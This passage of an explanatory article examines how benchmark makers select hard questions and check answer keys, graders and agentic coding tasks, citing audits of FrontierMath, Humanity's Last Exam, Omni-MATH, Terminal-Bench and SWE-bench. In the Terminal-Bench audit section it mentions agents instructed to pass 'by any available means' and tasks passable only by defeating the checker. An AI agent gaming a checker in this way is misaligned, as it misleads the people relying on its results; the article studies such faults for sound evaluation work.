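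Keeping one model's failures breaks that condition. In the worked example, if the makers measure difficulty by the average error of many models whose weaknesses are unrelated, all 1,000 questions will come out about equally hard. With only one difficulty level, there is nothing to reweight, and the adversary's 35% does not change. The makers could use the adversary's own pass rates to define the levels, but then they would already know its original score. So the correction works poorly in this case, though it works well when makers have deliberately added questions that are hard for models in general.

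### Whether the content changes too

Selecting questions that a model gets wrong can also shift a benchmark's subject matter. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, checked Adversarial NLI for this shift. A linguistics expert spent several hundred hours tagging 3,200 pairs with the kinds of reasoning needed to reach the right label. Each pair could have several tags. A second expert tagged 200 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 92% of the decisions about the main types.

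| Reasoning needed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inferences, such as negation, comparison and word meaning | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out who or what a word refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Wordplay, word order and implied meaning | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside facts and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

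Williams and colleagues expected numerical questions to become rarer. Writers found early on that they could fool BERT with numbers, but later models were trained on those examples and should have been harder to fool that way. The share of numerical questions did fall, from 40.8% to 20.3%, but this may be partly because round 3 added new kinds of text, including fiction, which contains few numbers.

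The new sources explain the fall in the share of numerical questions, and there is no sign that training the adversary on such questions caused it. Of the 3,200 pairs, 2,200 use Wikipedia passages, and 39.7% of those, or about 873, have the numerical tag. Rounds 1 and 2, which used only Wikipedia, account for 793 of them. That leaves about 80 of the 200 Wikipedia pairs in round 3, or 40%, the same share as in round 1.

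The rise in basic inferences between rounds 1 and 2 is more informative. Both rounds used Wikipedia, and with 1,000 pairs in each, a ten-point increase is too large to be chance. The adversary is the most likely cause, although writers also had more tries in round 2.

AdversarialQA has a clearer point of comparison because its passages come from SQuAD, a reading test whose question writers didn't have to fool a model. AdversarialQA's question writers did, and they asked fewer questions whose answers were dates, names or numbers and copied less from the passage. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions that fooled RoBERTa.

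Bartolo and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions of each kind and tested it on ordinary SQuAD questions, with partial credit for overlapping words. It scored 82.8 after training on ordinary questions, and 80.0, 75.1 and 72.1 after training on questions that had fooled BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa respectively. The score fell as the fooled model got stronger. They take this as a sign that the content was moving away from SQuAD's, though they note that RoBERTa may simply be bad at learning from questions designed to beat it.

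### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting questions that a model gets wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. They accept that this method can remove questions with trivial giveaways. Their main objection is that it can also remove all the questions that test a skill the task requires, if the model has already mastered that skill.

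This is Messick's construct underrepresentation. For example, if the adversary never gets a subtraction wrong, an arithmetic benchmark made only of the questions it got wrong may contain no subtraction. A later model that can't subtract would then lose no points for it.

Bowman and Dahl also worry about incentives. A developer can reach the top of such a benchmark with a model that makes fewer mistakes than the adversary, or with one that makes just as many mistakes but different ones. In the worked example, the second model is no better than the adversary, but it scores 80% to the adversary's 35% because it makes different mistakes. A developer could aim for different mistakes by avoiding the adversary's training data.

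Researchers who build these benchmarks had explained their reasons before Bowman and Dahl wrote. Nie and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks saturate quickly and that models do well on them by exploiting statistical patterns. People who write questions to fool a model can find weaknesses that a fixed test would miss, and if models master one round of questions, researchers can collect another. Le Bras and colleagues argue that people can remove only the clues they recognise as giving away the answer, while an algorithm can find the rest. Bartolo and colleagues report that their writers produced more varied questions than SQuAD's, with more paraphrasing and more questions that require combining several facts.

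The claim about variety can be true even if Bowman and Dahl are right to expect selection to make a dataset less diverse. Writers may try many new ways to be difficult while dropping the plain questions about dates and names that the model always gets right. That fits what happened in AdversarialQA, and it would help people find a model's weaknesses but make it harder to tell how well the model reads.

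Much of the defenders' other evidence concerns training. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a filtered third of SNLI and tested it on questions designed so that common shortcuts give the wrong answer. It scored 46% on one group of these questions, compared with 28% after training on all of SNLI. Nie and colleagues found that adding their data to the usual training sets improved results on several hard tests without lowering results on ordinary ones. These are good reasons to train on adversarial data, but they don't answer the objection, which is about testing. A test made only of questions that a model got wrong lacks the ordinary examples that developers can mix into training data for balance.

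Bowman and Dahl would still allow adversarial testing as an occasional contest between several systems, alongside a conventional benchmark for regular use.

### Choosing adversaries and what to keep

Makers who want to select for difficulty can limit the damage by running the adversary several times, which removes most of the luck. *FLEX* (2025), which tests whether models stay fair when a prompt pushes them towards bias, ran its adversary, GPT-3.5, five times on each candidate and dropped any that the model handled fairly at least three times. Applied to the 1,000 invented questions, this rule would keep about 189, all but one from the harder group. The adversary would score 20% on the kept questions in a new run.

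However, the equally good second model would still score 80%, so the unfair gap would grow from 45 points to 60. Repeated attempts identify the adversary's weaknesses more reliably, including those no other model has.

Using several adversaries reduces that problem. Suppose now that 100 of the 1,000 questions are hard for every model, and that each of three equally good models has another 100 hard questions of its own, scattered at random. The pass rates are the same as before. The makers can keep the questions that one model fails on a single attempt, or only those that two models both fail, and then test the third model on the questions they kept.

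| Adversaries | Questions kept | Of these, hard for every model | Adversary's score on a new run | Third model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 80 | 35% | 60% |
| Two | 80 | 64 | 25% | 33% |

With two adversaries, the unfair gap shrinks from 25 points to 8, and most of the remaining questions are hard for everyone. The benchmark also becomes much smaller, so its makers have to start with more questions. The adversaries should be as different from each other as possible. Adversarial NLI used several copies of RoBERTa, and XLNet still overtook RoBERTa.

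The third model in this example is held out, meaning it played no part in building the benchmark. Its score better measures how hard the questions have become, and Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary's score for this. Their results also imply that a newer model built on the same base model as the adversary doesn't count as held out.

Finally, makers can keep a random sample of the questions the adversary got right. In the first example, they could keep all 200 failures and a random 200 of the 800 successes, counting each success four times to restore the original proportions. On a new run, the adversary would get about 35% of the failures and 91% of the successes right, for a weighted score of 80%. The second model would also score 80%. The makers could still report scores on the 200 failures separately to show how much room for improvement remains.

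The random portion also shows whether a model has got worse at easy questions. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues trained a simple network on a version of CIFAR10 that left out the easiest images and added more hard ones. It scored 24% on the original mix of images, while the same kind of network trained on that mix scored 43%. A test made only of hard images would not have shown that the first network did worse on easy ones.

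## Checking that the harder questions still have correct answers

Benchmark makers who want models to fail won't take a low pass rate as a sign that the answer key is wrong. Keeping only the questions that models fail removes sound questions but hardly any faulty ones, and each round of rewriting can introduce new faults.

### How selection concentrates faults

Suppose a share e of a pool of questions is faulty, and a model passes a share a of the sound ones. If the model fails every faulty question and the makers keep everything it fails, the faulty share of the kept questions is

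e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The table applies this to a pool of 1,000 questions, 50 of them faulty, so e = 5%.

| Share of sound questions the model passes | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The same pool of questions yields a mostly sound benchmark if the adversary is mediocre and a mostly broken one if it is excellent. Keeping only the questions that several models all fail is fairer to each model, but it also raises the proportion of faulty questions, because *a* is then the share of sound questions that at least one of the models passes.

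The calculation assumes that nobody checks the questions and that the model never passes a faulty one. The second assumption is too strict, because a model can match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the question's author, by guessing, or by having memorised the key. If the model passes half of the faulty questions, the 34% in the table falls to 21%.

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 questions about images from 18 benchmarks. All 12 models failed the same 695 questions, and people confirmed that 27.8% of these, or about 193, were defective. That is less than 1% of the full set, so a small number of defective questions can make up a large share of those that every model fails. The other 500 or so had no confirmed defect, so deleting all 695 would have removed many good questions.

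Reviewing only the questions that every model fails can miss most of the faulty ones. Yuan and colleagues first removed questions that models could answer without the image or nearly always got right, which left 8,831. They then removed 1,569 of these because of a wrong answer key, an ambiguity or a risk of misgrading. At most 193 of the 1,569 were questions that all 12 models failed, so reviewing only those would have missed at least 1,376 faulty questions (88%).

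### How rewriting adds faults

Suppose a benchmark's makers start with sound questions that a model passes. Each rewrite has a 10% chance of making a question too hard for the model and a 5% chance of breaking the question. After each round, the makers rewrite the questions the model still passes.

| After round | Model passes | Too hard | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 61% | 26% | 13% |
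| 5 | 44% | 37% | 19% |

After five rounds, the score is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. Each round adds one broken question for every two hard ones, so broken questions make up one third of the failed questions after every round. But their share of the whole benchmark grows each round, and by then even a perfect solver could score only about 81%.

This assumes that the two probabilities stay the same, that each rewrite is independent, that the model fails every broken question, and that the makers leave failed questions alone. The share of broken questions could be higher if the makers use failed questions as examples for the next round.

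Checking after each round greatly reduces the number of broken questions. If the makers catch four out of five broken versions and restore the previous ones, the model scores 56% after five rounds, and only 9% of the questions it fails are broken. The benchmark also ends up with slightly more valid questions that are too hard for the model (40% instead of 37%), because the makers can rewrite the restored questions again.

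### Errors in problems written by experts

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of problems that take mathematicians hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians helped build it, and other experts reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity. A second group of reviewers checked a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

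Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath run from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right and started a full human review. It released the corrected version in June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes.

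| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Errors were no more common in Tier 4, the hardest tier, than in the others, but they were harder to repair. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 affected problems in Tier 4, compared with 5 of the 128 affected problems in the other tiers.

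The early estimate of 5% and the later 42% don't measure quite the same thing, because the early sample came from the 2024 version of the benchmark and the 42% may include errors that weren't fatal. Even so, a third is nearly seven times 5%. The most likely explanation is that a reviewer reading a colleague's long solution can easily miss a slip. An AI model can work through the problem from the start, and by 2026 models were good enough at mathematics for this to be useful.

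Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that correcting the errors raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 from roughly 35% to about 72.5%. It also says Epoch AI found that scores rose across the board and that the models' rankings stayed similar.

A rise of that size is barely possible. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 affected problems before, removing seven of them would raise its score from 35% to about 41%, and solving the 12 corrected ones would raise it to about 70%. That would explain nearly all of the rise, and the last few points could be luck in a new run.

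Rankings should stay stable if the errors hurt every model equally. If a third of the problems are faulty and every model fails them, a model that solves 90% of the sound problems scores 60%, and one that solves 60% of them scores 40%. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20, and no model can score above 67%. A reader who sees the stronger model's 60% will think it has much room to improve, although it already solves 90% of the sound problems.

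Conversely, if a model scores 80% without having memorised the answers, at most about 20% of the questions can be impossible to pass.

### Questions screened against models

An additional cause of errors in Humanity's Last Exam was that its makers selected questions that models failed. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) released the 2,500-question exam when models scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that the makers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered it correctly.

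Experts also reviewed the questions, but they spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to check the answers fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. A question with a wrong answer key was therefore almost certain to pass the first screen and had a fair chance of passing the expert review.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, used human experts and its own software to check the chemistry and biology answers against published research. It judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, The Decoder reports. The error rate among the submitted questions could have been lower, because screening removed the questions that models answered correctly. If 10% of the submitted questions had wrong answer keys, and the models answered 70% of the sound questions correctly but never matched a wrong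 key, screening would raise the faulty share to 27%.

An answer that conflicts with a published paper isn't always wrong, since papers conflict with each other. The exam's makers replied with their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Even if only about 18% of the answers are wrong, a model that answered every such question correctly would score about 82%.

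FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of the chemistry and biology questions, and other researchers later checked the whole exam for a version called HLE-Verified. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the HLE-Verified results for mathematics, where over 92% of the problems were valid but only 59.6% of the answers were. The other 40% of the answers are not necessarily wrong, because reviewers may have been unable to confirm some of them in a set this hard.

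These errors make scores on the original exam hard to interpret. *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% without tools and 57.9% with them. If a fifth of the answer keys are wrong and the model was marked wrong on all of those questions, then with tools it answered 72% of the remaining questions correctly. Claude Opus 5.5's 68% on HLE-Diamond isn't directly comparable, because both the model and the questions are different.

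### New answer keys for rewritten questions

Changing a question's numbers or conditions can change its correct answer. A language model usually writes the new answer, and it is more likely to make mistakes on harder questions.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether rewritten questions still had correct answers, using grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition-style problems from MATH, which has five levels of difficulty. Two of the three earlier rewriting methods they tested, Auto-Dataset and ITD, use a language model to reword a question or write a similar one. About 90% of the answers these two methods produced were correct at levels 1 and 2 of MATH, but only about 75% to 80% were correct at levels 4 and 5. Question quality didn't fall in the same way. At every level, 89% to 100% of the questions were clear, and a similar share were solvable.

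The third method, VarBench, turns a question into a template with a small program that calculates the answer whenever the numbers change. Its answers were correct more often, at 95% on GSM8K and 87% on MATH, but it produced usable rewrites for only 59% of the MATH questions.

These methods are meant to produce similar questions, not harder ones, and the levels refer to the original problems. But a maker who turns a level 2 problem into a level 4 problem will probably see more wrong keys too. The 5% chance of breaking a question in the rewriting example would then rise with each round. If it rose by two percentage points each time, from 5% to 13%, 45% of the failed questions would be broken after five rounds, compared with a third if it stayed at 5%.

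RePro, Zhou and colleagues' own system, accepts an answer only if a computer has checked a proof of it:

1. A language model rewrites the question without solving it, and a screening step discards versions that are ambiguous, contradictory or impossible.
2. Another model translates the question into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. A language model then compares the translation with the original wording three times, and the question stays only if it finds them consistent every time.
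3. A third model, the prover, gets up to three attempts to write a proof, and Lean checks each step.
4. A language model copies the answer from the proof, without doing any further calculation, and checks that it is the quantity the question asks for.

Lean catches the prover's mistakes in step 3 because it rejects any proof with an invalid step. With an ordinary language model, a wrong calculation that is stated confidently goes into the answer key unchecked.

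Lean can't check whether the translation matches the original question. If "more than 10" in the question becomes "at least 10" in Lean, the proof can be valid and the answer key still wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they only screen for such errors. People audited 2,400 rewritten questions from RePro and the other methods, and their judgments agreed with the automatic results every time, so translation errors were probably rare on problems of this kind.

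By RePro's own standard, every question it keeps has a correct answer, but it produced a verified rewrite for only 88% of the GSM8K questions and 59% of the MATH questions. On harder sets such as the AIME competition, the rate was so low that Zhou and colleagues left those sets out.

The questions that RePro couldn't rewrite are probably the ones that most need checking. On MATH, 80% of Auto-Dataset's answers were correct overall, and 87% were correct for the questions that RePro could also rewrite, which implies about 70% for the rest. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both percentages describe the same rewrites. That assumption fails on GSM8K, where more errors are reported for the questions that RePro could also rewrite than for the whole set.

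Proof checking therefore introduces its own bias towards questions the prover can solve. The prover here was a small 8-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one should solve more questions. Benchmark makers can also use Lean where it works and have people check the rest, as long as they don't drop a question just because the prover failed.

A verified answer key also makes a drop in scores easier to interpret. Within a single difficulty level of MATH, the small model Llama 3.2 3B scored up to 15 points lower on RePro's versions than on the originals. Wrong answer keys are very unlikely to be the reason. The remaining possible causes are memorised originals, sensitivity to wording and small differences in difficulty. Some other models scored higher on the new versions, often because the rewriting had made the questions' conditions clearer.

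### Correct answers that the grader marks wrong

A sound question with a correct key can still produce a wrong score if the grader doesn't recognise a correct answer. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied this in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. The benchmark comes with a grader called Omni-Judge, a language model that compares a model's answer with the key.

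A mathematician first read all the problems twice and edited 647 of them, for example to restore missing information. The mathematician also tagged 247 that don't suit this kind of grading. Of these, 115 require a proof, although the answer key may contain only a phrase like "Yes, proven", and 54 require an estimate, although the key contains an exact number. The revised benchmark is called Omni-MATH-2.

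Five models then answered the 4,181 untagged problems, and both Omni-Judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini graded the answers. The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and traced 14 to faults in the dataset. Excluding those, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the sampled disagreements, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different.

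In one problem, the key gives the answer as a sum:

min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + min(n − 2, 5) + … + min(1, 2n − 1)

GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. This always equals the reference answer (for n = 4, both are 7), but proving this takes some work, and Omni-Judge marked GPT-5's answer wrong.

The answers to harder problems tend to be harder to compare. Omni-Judge gave Gemini 3 Pro a score 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of the problems, and 12.0 points lower on the hardest quarter. It gave Kimi K2 Thinking a score 1.5 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter, but 3.9 points higher on the hardest. If a benchmark maker adds harder problems but keeps the old grader, scores may therefore fall partly because of the grading.

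Grading errors can also change the ranking of models. Gemini 3 Pro moved to first place when GPT-5 mini did the grading. A wrong answer key tends to lower the score of every model that solves the problem, while a weak grader lowers the scores of models that write their answers in a form it doesn't recognise.

When the answer key is wrong, a better grader doesn't help and can even make the grading worse. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, because 9² + 2² = 85 is divisible by 9 × 2 − 1 = 17. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers all such pairs. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because it was told to trust the key, while Omni-Judge marked it correct but gave faulty reasons.

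Graders may also penalise a model for pointing out that a question is faulty. Omni-MATH has 61 problems that originally came with an image. For 28 of them, GPT-5 replied that it didn't have enough information, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed that it was right. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

A model can also give the expected answer to a flawed question. One problem asks for the smallest positive whole number that doesn't appear in any problem statement of a particular competition. Nobody could know this without the competition's question sheets, yet GPT-5 gave the expected answer, perhaps because its training data included them.

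FrontierMath avoids many of these grading problems by having a model submit a short program that returns its answer as a number or other mathematical object. A script then compares that answer with the answer key. This doesn't work for written proofs, and automatic checkers can also have faults, as they do in some coding tasks.

### Questions that few people can solve

Questions that only a few specialists understand take a lot of expert time to check. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought together thirty expert reviewers for two days to grade the work of five AI systems on ten problems. They graded at most 50 solutions, so each took more than one working day of expert time on average. The reviewers also judged the writing and citations, but checking a benchmark with hundreds of such problems would still take a great deal of expert time.

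Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that AI testing is reaching a point where people can't reliably write hard questions, confirm the answers, or tell a real challenge from an ambiguous question. Their proposal relies on specific errors often being easy to check even when the whole solution isn't. For example, someone who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to see that a counterexample refutes one of its steps.

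In one experiment, eight models each wrote a question and its answer in each of 44 fields of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. The other models looked for flaws in each question and its answer, and any confirmed flaw disqualified the question. The other models then answered the remaining questions, and the model that wrote each question tried to find a specific error in their answers. Judge models ruled on every claimed error. When the judges weren't unanimous, people with a master's degree or PhD in mathematics or computer science decided, which took about 90 hours in all.

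An answer counts as correct here if no critic has convincingly shown that it is wrong, which is a weaker standard than being correct. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question, where both answers met this standard. It found that the answers in 160 pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. When both answers came from the strongest models, at most 0.4% of pairs were contradictory, but two strong models can also make the same mistake.

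The resulting ranking of the models correlated at 0.85 with their ranking on the AIME 2025 competition. This is modest support, because the eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and almost any reasonable mathematics test would put those two in the right order. The evidence on checking is more useful to benchmark makers. Weak models were much better at finding errors than at avoiding them. Judged against GPT-5.4, the models' error claims were right 88% to 96% of the time, while the share of their own answers that were correct ranged from 16% to 99%.

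A benchmark's makers could use this approach and still keep their answer key. They could ask several models to look for errors in each question and its answer, then have people judge whether each specific error the models claim to find is real. The method suits mathematics and programming better than history or law, because people can usually point to a concrete mistake in a proof or a program.

Another option is to use questions that need no answer key. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, which checks the proof. Of the five models they tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the others solved none. People still have to state each conjecture correctly in Lean, and nobody knows beforehand how many of the problems models could solve.

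### A procedure for checking a harder benchmark

1. Have at least two people or models solve each question without seeing the key.
2. Investigate every question that any of the tested models fails, along with a random sample of those they all pass.
3. Repair or remove the faulty questions, and set aside those that nobody can confirm.
4. Score all the models again and publish the old and new results together.

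Solvers shouldn't see the answer key, because people tend to find reasons why an answer they are given is right. For example, the experts who reviewed GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro blamed the model's knowledge of finance for one error, although the key relied on a rough approximation. Yuan and colleagues had a panel of five models examine suspicious questions, but showed them the key and, in a second round, one another's judgments. This works for narrowing down a long list, but it makes all five models more likely to accept the same mistake.

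When two independent solvers give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, that is strong evidence that the key is wrong. Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong, each solver is right 80% of the time, and two solvers who are both wrong give the same answer 10% of the time. In that case, the probability that the key is wrong is about 95%. If solvers who are both wrong agree half the time, as similar language models might, the probability falls to 78%. The solvers should therefore be as different from each other as possible, and a person should make the final decision.

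For multiple-choice questions, the solvers should also judge each distractor separately. If there are too many failures to investigate at once, reviewers can use statistical methods to decide where to start. Stanford HAI reports that 84% of the questions flagged by one such method had real flaws.

Models also pass some faulty questions, and the makers need the random sample in step 2 to estimate how many. Suppose a model passes 350 of 500 questions. Reviewers find 45 faulty questions among the 150 it failed. They also check a random 100 of the questions it passed and find two with wrong answer keys. That suggests about seven faulty questions among the 350, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to about 22. In total, about 52 of the 500 questions, or 10%, are estimated to be faulty.

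The makers then remove 15 of the 45 faulty questions and correct the answer keys of the other 30. The model's saved answers match 24 of the new keys, but it loses credit for the two questions it had passed by matching a wrong key. Its score rises from 350 out of 500, or 70%, to 372 out of 485, or 77%. If the makers reword a question as well as correcting its key, the saved answers no longer count, and the makers have to run the models again.

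Reviewing only one model's failures would bias the comparison, because every correction could raise that model's score, while faults that lower only other models' scores would remain. Reviewers should look at the failures of all the models, preferably without knowing which model gave which answer. A company that checks a benchmark with its own model should be especially careful, since that model will tend to flag questions where its answer differs from the answer key.

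Removing every question whose answer nobody can confirm makes the benchmark easier and may eliminate its most advanced topics, but keeping them leaves an unknown number of wrong answers in the answer key. The benchmark's makers can report one score with these questions and one without, and recheck the unconfirmed answers when better solvers are available.

Outside groups have begun to do some of this work. In October, Stewart (2026) announced Benchmark Reviews in *The Epoch Brief*. In these reviews, Epoch AI audits benchmarks and labels them verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge.

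## Checking coding and computer tasks that no system completes

In a coding or computer task, an AI agent edits files or operates software, sometimes for hours, and a program then checks the result. If every agent fails, the benchmark's makers have to find out whether the task was too hard or some part of it was broken.

### The parts of a task

A task has an instruction, an environment (the files, software and machine that the agent uses), a reference solution by the task's author, an automatic checker, and limits on time and memory. Two studies together found faults in all of these parts. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark, and repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded failures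 of agents operating websites and desktop programs.

| Part | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Instruction | It didn't mention that a database file had to stay identical, byte for byte |
| Environment | The task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data |
| Reference solution | It stopped working when outside software changed |
| Checker | It rejected a correct list of recommended books |
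| Limits | The memory limit was too low for the reference solution |

Whatever broke a task's reference solution may also stop an agent from completing the task, though the broken solution itself doesn't make the agent fail. Without a working solution, the benchmark's makers also have no proof that anyone can complete the task.

The most common fault in Terminal-Bench 2.0 was a mismatch between a task's instruction and its checker. Agents passed five of the tasks at most 15% of the time before repairs and more than half the time afterward. The old checkers had often rejected valid work.

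Dong and colleagues found that 23 of the 150 recorded failures (15.3%) should not have counted as failures. In 16 cases the checker had rejected satisfactory work, and in the other 7 the task itself was broken. They looked only at failures, so their results don't show how many passes were incorrect.

Time limits also affect scores. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on the repaired benchmark with one harness (the software that gives a model its tools) than with a slower one. Most of the gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, so it came mainly from the time limit.

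### Running the reference solution and an empty one

Two inexpensive control runs catch some of these faults. The checker should accept the reference solution and reject an empty solution, which does nothing.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent giving only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, which was more than an agent based on GPT-4o passed. Some tasks request things the airline's rules forbid, so an agent that does nothing can appear to have refused correctly. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of 146 tasks in τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, still gave full marks for doing nothing. The empty control is most useful for checking tasks that agents pass, so the reference control matters more when every agent fails a task.

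Anyone testing models has to run the reference solutions on their own equipment. When Zhang and colleagues ran them for the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, 22 failed, 10 ended without a verdict, and one could not start because its environment didn't build. They attribute these failures to their own setup rather than the benchmark. A model's failure on any of those 33 tasks in the same setup would be weak evidence about its ability.

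### What the Terminal-Bench 3 audit found

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audits the records kept while contributors were building Terminal-Bench 3. The records cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs, of which 21,219 were ordinary attempts by agents. The others were reference runs, empty runs, and runs in which an agent was told to pass by any available means.

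On 125 tasks, no ordinary attempt passed. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues asked the following questions about each task, in order, and gave it the label for the first question answered "yes".

| Question | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reference solution fail? | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Did infrastructure faults cause at least half of the ordinary failures? | Dominated by infrastructure | 8 |
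| Is there firm evidence that an agent can pass by defeating the checker? | Passable only by defeating the checker | 4 |
| Did the reference solution run at least once and pass every time? | Candidate for a truly unsolved task | 78 |
| None of these | Undecided | 21 |

The order affects the counts, because a task with a broken reference solution and an unreliable environment gets only the first label. Using thresholds near 50% for infrastructure faults, instead of 50% itself, changed the labels of only one to three tasks.

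Agents failed all 33 attempts at iron-codex, a surviving candidate, and half of those attempts used more than 275,000 output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces). Another task, pipeline-tied-weights, also had a pass rate of zero, but infrastructure faults ended all 18 attempts before the agents had done substantial work.

The published counts imply that there is no record of a reference solution passing any of the 21 undecided tasks. The makers could settle many of these cases by running the solutions.

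Most of the 639 tasks were not in the first public release, Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has only 74. The audit is therefore better evidence of what makers find while building a benchmark than of the error rate in the finished one. Even the released tasks needed more work, and for version 4.0 the Terminal-Bench team fixed 19 tasks, removed 8, and gave every task an eight-hour time limit.

### How much a passing reference solution proves

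Only 25 of the 78 candidates had two or more recorded runs of the reference solution. The other 53 depend on a single run, which is weak evidence that a task works reliably. A reference solution that fails one time in five has an 80% chance of passing one run but an 11% chance of passing ten in a row. Bercovich, a co-author of the audit, recommends that makers require the checker to run hundreds of times without a failure.

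Repeated runs still don't show that the checker accepts other correct solutions. Task authors often write the checker around their own solution, so it may require details that aren't in the instruction. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues therefore don't claim that the 78 tasks are intrinsically hard. They also note that agents may spend most of their time installing software and never reach the part meant to be difficult.

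### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how common overly strict checkers can be. It has 500 software problems from open-source projects, each with the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems, or about 82:

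- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular implementation details and rejected other working fixes.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

In one problem, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer who fixes the bug but gives the function another name will fail the tests.

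The two control runs wouldn't reveal this fault, because the developers' own fix uses the right name. Zhang and colleagues ran the reference fixes for 140 SWE-bench Verified problems three times each, and all passed every time. Some of the 78 Terminal-Bench candidates could have the same kind of fault.

The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because faulty problems are more common among those that a strong model fails. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the full set. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

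That ceiling isn't exact, because models sometimes pass flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, but the model's reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, so higher scores could partly reflect exposure to the answers during training.

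OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It then audited SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and it withdraws the recommendation. An automated review with a final human judgment found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

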